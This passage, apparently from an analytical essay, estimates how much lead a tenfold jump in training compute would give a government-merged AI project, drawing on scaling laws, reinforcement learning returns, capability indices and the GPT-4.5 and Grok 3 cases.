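That is probably too extreme, because it leaves out the gain from the transformer, which improved efficiency even at a fixed scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, uses an earlier version of the same results to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months as runs actually grew. A doubling every 13 months is 1.9-fold a year, which makes the lead about 14 months.

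*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has a simple model of an extreme case. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, capability equals

min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If algorithms are ahead of compute, capability is T × T, so a tenfold jump in compute multiplies it by 100. The baseline also grows faster, by 4 × 4 = 16 times a year, so it takes 20 months to catch up, the same as the lead in training compute. If compute is ahead of algorithms, capability is A × T, and with threefold algorithmic progress a year the lead is 11 months. The value of the jump therefore depends on whether developers already have good ideas that need larger runs, which outsiders can't easily tell.

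An estimate of 20 months may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across several orders of magnitude, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If half of a threefold yearly gain, measured in logarithms, depends on scale, the half that doesn't is about 1.7-fold a year, and the lead is again about 14 months.

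### Subtracting delays

All of these leads assume that the larger run finishes on the day the government decides to do it. But the project has to merge the companies' teams and hardware, do trial runs and then train the model, while the baseline keeps growing.

The time needed for a merger is the hardest to estimate because there is no close precedent. Building the hardware alone can take months. xAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally count as very impressive for a project of that kind. A merger would start with working data centers, but the companies would have to get their different chips and software to work together.

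Trial runs take time because small tests don't reliably predict what will happen in a large run. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important improvement can also look modest in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Larger runs also break in new ways. Patel and Han mention unstable training and hardware that runs out of memory.

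*My picture of the present in AI* assumes three months for the final run of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to Berg and Ho's hundred days.

Suppose a government decides today to train a model with ten times the compute of the largest existing one. It spends three months on the merger, three months on trial runs and a hundred days on the final run, for a total of about 9.3 months. The first two figures are fairly optimistic assumptions. Suppose also that compute elsewhere grows fourfold a year, that algorithms improve threefold a year, and that none of the algorithmic improvement depends on scale.

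| Stage completed | Lead in size (months) | Lead in capability, project adopts new algorithms (months) | Lead in capability, project keeps its original algorithms (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 19.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Merger | 16.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
| Trial runs | 13.9 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Final run | 10.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

Ordinary runs grow 2.9-fold during those 9.3 months, so the project's run is only 3.4 times the size of the largest ordinary run by the time it finishes. Each month of delay shortens the project's lead in size by a month.

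The loss in capability depends on how quickly the project adopts new algorithms while it prepares. If it keeps pace with everyone else, it falls behind only on compute, and each month of delay shortens its lead by a little over half a month. The loss rises to a full month if it never updates its initial methods. A real project would probably fall between the two, because a merged organization may be slow to agree on changes but would hardly ignore nine months of research.

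These delays reduce the gain only if the tenfold jump is measured against the largest run on the day of the decision. If it is measured against the baseline on the day the run finishes, the tenfold figure already accounts for the delays, and subtracting them would count them twice.

Merging the companies could also speed up the project by combining their private methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The differences between the leading companies are presumably much smaller. But if combining their methods made training even twice as efficient, it would add 3.3 months to the capability lead, enough to make up for the whole merger in this example.

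Pooling alone leaves much less room for delay. It gives a 4.5-fold jump, which is a 13-month lead in size, and less than four months of that lead remain after the same 9.3 months of preparation and training. The lead in capability is about two months if the project keeps its algorithms up to date, and otherwise there is none. Even with the tenfold jump, the lead in capability would be less than one month if merging took a year instead of three months.

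## What scaling laws predict from ten times the compute

A lead of 11 or 20 months measures how long others would need to catch up, but not how much better the larger model would be. Researchers use scaling laws to predict how far its error would fall. The standard scaling law, from 2022, covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of the compute, and the gains from it are harder to predict.

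### The loss formula

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

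loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, so it measures how unpredictable the text is. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

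The published coefficients were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. Their corrected version is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

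The correction also removes an inconsistency. The original coefficients implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The corrected coefficients imply about 20.

### How to divide ten times the compute

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less text. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the text by 1 percent. The first term of the reducible loss shrinks by a percent of its value (about 0.35 percent), and the second grows by b percent (about 0.37 percent). The best split is the one at which these changes cancel out:

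a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

To keep this balance on a larger budget, the developer has to shrink both terms by the same factor. The exponents are almost equal, so N and D must grow by almost the same factor. Their product grows tenfold, so each grows by about √10, or 3.2. The corrected exponents give 3.26 times the parameters and 3.07 times the text.

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the existing model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

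The table applies the corrected formula to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and to one ten times larger.

| | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.3 trillion | 7.5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 36 trillion | 110 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Reducible loss | 0.047 | 0.031 |
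| Total loss | 1.864 | 1.848 |

Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 34 percent and total loss by less than 1 percent. Another tenfold increase would cut the remaining reducible loss by a third. Halving reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

The exact split between model size and training text matters less than the long debate about it suggests. Reducible loss would still fall by 28 percent if the developer spent the whole increase on a larger model and added no text, and by about the same amount if the developer kept the model at 2.3 trillion parameters and trained it on 360 trillion tokens. Developers often lean toward the second option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

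### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller run in the table uses about 170,000 times as much compute as those runs, and about 850 times as much as Chinchilla, the model they trained to check their prediction.

The formula can't predict the absolute loss of such large models with any confidence. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, about twice the 0.016 reduction in loss from the tenfold step. The percentage fall in reducible loss is more stable because it depends only on the exponents. Raising or lowering both exponents by their standard error of 0.02 changes the fall to 35 or 32 percent. The original coefficients give a fall of 30 percent, despite a much higher starting reducible loss of 0.079.

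But those error bars apply to one set of models trained on one mixture of text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the same formula to several text collections and gets exponents for model size from 0.16 to 0.71. Across that range, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by anywhere from roughly a quarter to a half. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the formula's errors grow outside the range of the fitted models. In one test, the error far outside that range was about three times the error inside it.

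The advice on how to split compute between model size and training data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its main recommendation. So "a third of the reducible loss" is a reasonable central estimate, but it describes the models of 2022. Today's developers use better data and mixture-of-experts networks, and they don't publish the fits needed to update the estimate.

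### From lower loss to harder tasks

A fall of 0.016 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1.6 percent higher on average. Over a passage of a thousand tokens, these gains compound and raise the probability of the whole passage by a factor of almost eight million.

The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. Many tokens are easy for any large model, such as the end of a common phrase, and others are impossible to guess, such as a stranger's phone number. Most of what remains to be learned is in the tokens between these extremes, which include some that people want a model to get right, such as the next step of a proof.

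Small improvements matter most in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 3 percent of steps, and a larger model cuts this to 2 percent. The chance of completing a hundred-step task rises from 5 to 13 percent. For a ten-step task it rises from 74 to 82 percent, and for a thousand-step task it stays near zero. (This assumes that mistakes fall by a third along with the reducible loss, which nothing in the formula guarantees.)

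Test scores therefore tend to follow S-curves. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) shows this for the compute that models use to answer questions. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, scores rise slowly at first, climb in a nearly straight line from about 20 to 80 percent, and then flatten. If training compute has a similar effect, and a tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by four, a score of 50 percent rises to 80 percent, but a score of 1 percent rises only to about 4 percent, and one of 95 percent to about 99 percent. A government that judged its giant training run by a test on which models already scored 1 or 95 percent might conclude that it had wasted its money.

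In a narrow field, researchers can measure how loss translates into ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters that were pretrained on human games and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss predicted how the models ranked on puzzles afterward, with a rank correlation that strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. But the researchers had to fit that relationship to puzzle scores, and it can't be derived from loss alone. For general ability, the closest equivalent is a fitted link between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that link needs evidence from real models such as GPT-4.5.

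### When text runs short

The larger run in the example needs 110 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow 50% by 2030. After adjusting for quality and repetition and adding images, video and audio, it expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available for training by then. Even the low figure is enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but not for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Berg and Ho described, for which the corrected formula recommends about 670 trillion tokens.

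A participant in *How well does RL scale* (2025), an online discussion, expected the shortage sooner, with natural text running out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The example's larger run falls in that range. Such estimates depend heavily on how much of the web is worth training on, and companies don't publish what they reject.

The formula gives a lower bound on the gain if we assume the developer finds no new text. With ten times the compute, the developer could train a model with 23 trillion parameters on the same 36 trillion tokens. That is about 1.6 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for GPT-3. Reducible loss would fall by the 28 percent mentioned above. A developer with plenty of text could match that with 6.4 times the original compute, which takes 16 months to reach at fourfold annual growth. A full tenfold increase takes 20 months, so the jump would keep most of its value without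 new text.

A second tenfold jump, spent on making the model another ten times larger, would reduce the remaining reducible loss by only 18 percent, because the loss from limited text would still be 0.023. Even an infinitely large model could not remove more than about half of the original reducible loss.

Repeating text falls somewhere between these two cases. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that every token is new, so it can't predict how much a second or third reading adds. If repeated text were as good as new text, the jump would yield the full 34 percent. If it were worthless, the developer could still get 28 percent by skipping it and building the larger model.

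Synthetic text, which one model writes for another to learn from, takes little compute to produce compared with training. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 2.3-trillion-parameter model could write the missing 74 trillion tokens with about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 percent of the compute used in the larger run. Epoch AI speculates that synthetic data could increase the supply substantially.

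Making text that teaches the larger model something is harder. A developer could train a model on endless generated weather reports and lower its loss on weather reports without improving its programming. Good data can also reduce the amount a model needs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter.

### What reinforcement learning adds

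A developer that runs out of text can still use more compute for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. Developers used little compute for this at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

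The best-known estimate, Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), finds low returns to reinforcement learning compute. It compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer each question, its score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. When OpenAI trained it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the second gain is about half as large, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in the compute used to answer each question. Matching a hundredfold increase in that compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

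Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In that case, the developer pays once for the training and again every time somebody uses the model. Early gains cost little because reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

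Ord's estimate relies on little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the slopes come from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small expense. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1's training.

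The cost of longer reasoning may also be temporary. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27 percent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score that December.

Participants in *How well does RL scale* also objected that reinforcement learning lets models do things the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of extra thinking, so comparing them on tasks both can manage misses the main benefit. Ord replied that using those new abilities still requires longer and more expensive reasoning.

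Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, and he had linked this to how little information a model gets from each attempt. The other objection was that if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, its line on a plot of performance against the logarithm of compute would be lower but just as steep. The line would be flatter only if reinforcement learning became less efficient as training continued.

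Longer attempts could cause this, because the model gets only one reward at the end of each. Ord noted that attempts by DeepSeek's R1 grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope but not cut it to a third. The participant who raised the objection guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining does. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then match a 3.2- to 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute, compared with 2.2-fold on Ord's figures.

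### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues provide better data than the o1 charts, though for smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and found that scores follow an S-curve up to a ceiling. In their formula,

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from its starting value to the ceiling, and s is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

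The steepness was about 2 for the paper's best method. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute from a tenth of M raises the model from 1 to 50 percent of its possible gain. The same increase from M raises it from 50 to 99 percent, and from ten times M it adds almost nothing. Outsiders don't know where the leading developers are on their curves.

The ceiling applies to one model with one set of problems and one training method, and developers can raise it. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning and larger batches of problems both raised it. A larger model helped even more, surpassing the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. A state that used its entire tenfold increase in compute for more reinforcement learning on an existing model could hit a ceiling that a larger model would have raised.

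Results from 2026 haven't settled how soon the curve bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were nearly identical over the fitted range. When the researchers continued training to almost twice that compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version also trained on coding leveled off. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Neither they nor Khatri and colleagues tested a forecast over anything close to a tenfold increase in compute.

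Cheng and colleagues also found that practice in one subject can harm performance in others. Even in mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, because they used a narrower range of methods. But practice in mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent on a planning task that the original model rarely managed.

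### Where the extra compute goes

The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* are the most direct evidence on how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games in pretraining improved faster with reinforcement learning, and a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter model. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a national project, but the advice to enlarge both stages probably does.

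A rough calculation for large models supports the same advice. Suppose a developer splits its training compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Ord believes xAI did for Grok 4, and then gets ten times as much. The table uses the corrected loss formula for pretraining and Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, and it assumes there is enough text for pretraining.

| Extra compute goes to | Growth of pretraining | Growth of reinforcement learning | Fall in reducible loss | Reinforcement learning gain, as extra compute at use |
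|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 19× | none | 41% | none |
| Both equally | 10× | 10× | 34% | 3.2× |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | 19× | none | 4.4× |

Returns diminish in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so splitting the extra compute evenly between them keeps most of the gain from each. If there were no new text for the extra pretraining, the 34 percent would fall to 28 percent. If newer methods have made reinforcement learning twice as efficient per tenfold step as Ord estimates, the 3.2-fold gain becomes tenfold, provided the model is still well below its ceiling.

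The project could also use its chips to run the finished model. On Ord's figures, giving the model ten times as much compute for each question improves performance as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. A government with a few very important problems might prefer that, but it would need the extra compute again for every question.

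## What tenfold steps have bought in measured capability

Scaling laws predict how far a model's error will fall, but a government would want to know how much more the model could do. Comparisons between models of different sizes that a company trained by the same methods suggest that a tenfold increase in compute is worth about eight months of recent progress. Cases where a company suddenly used about ten times as much compute as before give a roughly similar estimate, but something besides the compute changed in every one of them.

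### Putting models on one scale

Any single test covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while o3 would get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier test of common sense. Neither test can measure how far apart the two models are.

Ho and colleagues solved this problem by linking tests through the models that had taken several of them. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and described every score with one formula:

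score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. The steepness s sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers looked for the values that best fit all the scores at once. They fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1.

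On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any link between capability and compute is a finding rather than an assumption.

### The gain within the Llama families

A plot of every model's capability against its training compute would credit compute with some of what better algorithms did, because newer models tend to have more of both. Ho and colleagues avoided this with the same comparison within three Llama generations that gave their rate of algorithmic progress. Within each family they fitted a straight line:

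capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for the return to compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, a gain of 0.39 units takes 0.70 years, or about eight months. The gap in capability between o1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, is close to 0.39 units.

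The table shows the same calculation for each family and for two other estimates in the paper. The last column uses a link to time horizon, explained below.

| Models used to measure the slope | k | Gain from ten times the compute (units) | Months at 0.55 units a year | Time horizon grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 6 | 2.8× |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 8 | 3.6× |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.39 | 8 | 4.2× |
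| First Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 9 | 4.6× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 10 | 5.5× |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.51 | 11 | 6.5× |

The bottom row has the bias that the family method avoids, so 11 months is probably too high. Ho and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main estimate because its developer, Alibaba, may have trained the smaller models partly on the output of larger ones. This would make the small models better than their own training compute explains, which would make the slope too shallow.

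This eight-month lead does not independently support the nine-month lead calculated earlier from the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress, because Ho and colleagues got both numbers from the same scores and slopes. A lower k makes compute look less valuable and algorithms more valuable, so both leads shrink.

Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research nonprofit METR measures it, mostly on software tasks. Ho and colleagues matched METR's results to their own scale and got

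time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

When C rises by 0.39, the time horizon grows about fourfold, so a model that could handle one-hour tasks would handle four-hour tasks equally reliably. The researchers fitted this relationship on about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation. They call the interpretation fairly speculative.

### Weak points of the estimate

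The average slope comes from three families with four models each, all made by one company. The newest dates from July 2024, before the first reasoning models, and the largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 13 times as much, and a run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take about 130 times as much. No developer has published a family of reasoning models with known training compute, so nobody outside the companies can measure the slope for the kind of model a national project would build.

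The method also assumes that better algorithms raise b without changing k. If some of them raise k, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, extra compute improves today's models more than it improved the Llama models. Ho and colleagues had too few large models to test this.

Reducing all abilities to one number hides differences that may matter to a government. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their general capability predicts, and worse on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to do better than predicted on the image test. A gain of 0.39 units is an average over many tests, probably with too many on mathematics and reasoning. A project focused on one field could gain much more or much less.

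Companies may also prepare their models for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests that leading developers report in their announcements with tests that they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported tests. The difference was not statistically significant, but it equals almost a third of the gain from a tenfold step.

### At the current pace

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points, and a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 9 points.

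Epoch AI traces the reasoning era from a score of 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rise of 14 points a year. At that rate, a 9-point gain is again about eight months of progress. At the 6 points a year of models without reasoning, the same gain would take 18 months. An estimate made in early 2024 could therefore have correctly given the usual answer of a year and a half, because other models were improving more slowly then, not because the larger model would have been any better.

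The 14-point trend may not last either. Epoch AI's data end in August 2026, when the trend line had reached about 164 and no model had yet beaten Fable 5's 162. But that gap of about two points is well within the normal scatter, and the data don't include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

The index also gives some reason to doubt the figure of 9 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took 0.72, 6.3 and 38 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their Llama 3.1 versions now score 115, 125 and 129. The middle model used about nine times the compute of the smallest and scored 10 points higher. The largest used six times the compute of the middle one and scored only 3.5 points higher, a rate of 4.5 points per tenfold increase. If that rate held for today's largest runs, a tenfold jump would bring four months of progress instead of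 eight. Each score is uncertain by several points, though, so the apparent decline could be noise.

### A comparison with human experts

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes a model about 1.2 standard deviations better, measured against the range of ability among people in a profession. Greenblatt also guessed that the increase lets the model's owner run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast.

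A standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities are spread. In a profession of two million, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. A tenfold increase in training compute would move a model a little more than the one standard deviation between them.

Greenblatt started with exams that many people take. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT for law schools and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain across these three exams and two parts of the GRE was 1.2. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so a tenfold step raised scores by about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. The gains were similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. Results in competitive programming and the AIME mathematics competition improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview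 to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought the earlier step was probably about as large.

Two other comparisons gave much higher numbers. People with brains 12 percent larger than average score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extrapolating that to a brain ten times larger gives a gain of 6 standard deviations, or 3 if ten times the training compute is more like a brain about three times larger. A comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, gave 2 to 4 standard deviations. Greenblatt gave more weight to the language models but raised the estimate slightly because of these other figures.

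Greenblatt warned of "huge error bars" and called the post more speculative than usual. The exam results compare AI with test-takers, but Greenblatt applied them to professionals. The estimate is also meant for AI that already matches top researchers, so it extrapolates well beyond GPT-4. It concerns effective compute, so a project would get the full gain from a tenfold jump in training compute only if its algorithms were as good as everyone else's.

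### Four steps by OpenAI and xAI

If a tenfold increase in compute alone adds about 9 points to a model's ECI score, real steps of that size should add at least as much, because algorithms also improve between releases. The table compares four steps, using Epoch AI's scores and dates.

| Step | Growth in training compute | ECI score | Gain | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 10× | 126 to 138 | 11 | 23 |
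| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | probably below 1× | 138 to 150 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok-2 to Grok 3 | 12× to 15× | 131 to 139 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 1.1× to 1.4× | 139 to 147 | 8 | 3 |

Two of the steps used about ten times the compute and two used little or no extra, but the gains are about the same size. So these releases can't confirm the 9 points without a closer look at what else the companies changed.

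### GPT-4.5

OpenAI planned GPT-4.5 as a tenfold step. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing it as "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to train the model across several, as a national project probably would. The model was expensive to run. Lockwood lists $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

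tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on that trend or above it. Many users were still disappointed when it came out in February 2025, and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw it. Their disappointment is poor evidence about compute, because they saw little progress only by comparing GPT-4.5 with everything OpenAI had released since GPT-4, including several updates and the first reasoning models.

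GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 reflects both extra compute and nearly two years of other advances. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4. Ten times the compute should have added 0.39 units, and nearly two years of better algorithms, at their rate of 0.3 units a year, should have added almost 0.6 more. GPT-4.5 gained only about half of that total, partly because their rate includes progress from reasoning training, which OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5.

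GPT-4o is a better starting point. Its November 2024 version came out three months before GPT-4.5, and it isn't a reasoning model either. GPT-4.5 scores 8 ECI points higher. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, GPT-4.5 had between five and six times its compute, and the Llama slope predicts a gain of about 7 points. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI worked out GPT-4o's compute from its test scores, and such estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. (It once used the same method to put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. That figure is no help here, because it already assumes a link between compute and scores.)

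Reasoning training raised scores more than GPT-4.5's larger training run did. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. o1, which came out before GPT-4.5, scores 13 points above the November version of GPT-4o. Even o3-mini scores 4 points higher than GPT-4.5, though tmychow describes it as 50 times cheaper.

OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same training, and the two gains would presumably have added together to some extent, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute per attempt, the methods needed a lot of testing, and good training problems were scarce. With competitors catching up, OpenAI got faster results from a smaller model. A government could face the same choice after its own jump. The best model in the country might be a smaller one for several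 months while researchers worked out how to post-train the larger one.

GPT-4.5 is fairly good evidence that ten times the pretraining compute still improves a model by roughly the expected amount. It can't show how much ten times the compute helps when a developer enlarges both stages of training, as a national project probably should.

### Grok 3

xAI took a similar step at about the same time. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claims ten times the compute of earlier leading models, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that the company's researchers put it at 10 to 15 times Grok-2's compute. Epoch AI's estimates agree. It puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has put Grok 3 at 3.5 or 4.6 × 10²⁶, an increase of 12 to 15 times.

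Grok 3 scores 8 points above the last version of Grok-2. That is 7 to 8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or about six or seven months of progress at the current pace. If xAI also improved its algorithms between the two models, less of the gain came from compute. The scores are also uncertain, so the true gain could be several points higher or lower.

Other details suggest that a good developer could get more from Grok 3's training compute than xAI did. Redwood Research thought xAI's algorithms were probably somewhat worse than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grok 3 also generates text about twice as fast as GPT-4.5, so it is probably much smaller. A smaller model takes less compute to run and is easier to train with reinforcement learning, but xAI would have got a lower pretraining loss from the same compute with a larger one. Redwood Research also said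 the public figures for Grok 3's compute might be too high, in which case each tenfold increase added more than 8 points.

xAI's own results show how uneven the benefit of a larger model can be. With reasoning turned off, Grok 3 answered 44 percent of the factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, while the smaller Grok 3 mini answered 22 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they scored 80 and 79 percent. In the 2024 AIME competition Grok 3 scored 52 percent and the small model 40 percent. But the small model reached 96 percent when xAI let it reason, more than the larger model's extra size could achieve on its own.

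Grok 3 didn't give xAI much of a lead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released the same month, scores almost 3 points higher. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a tenth of Grok 3's training compute.

### Grok 4

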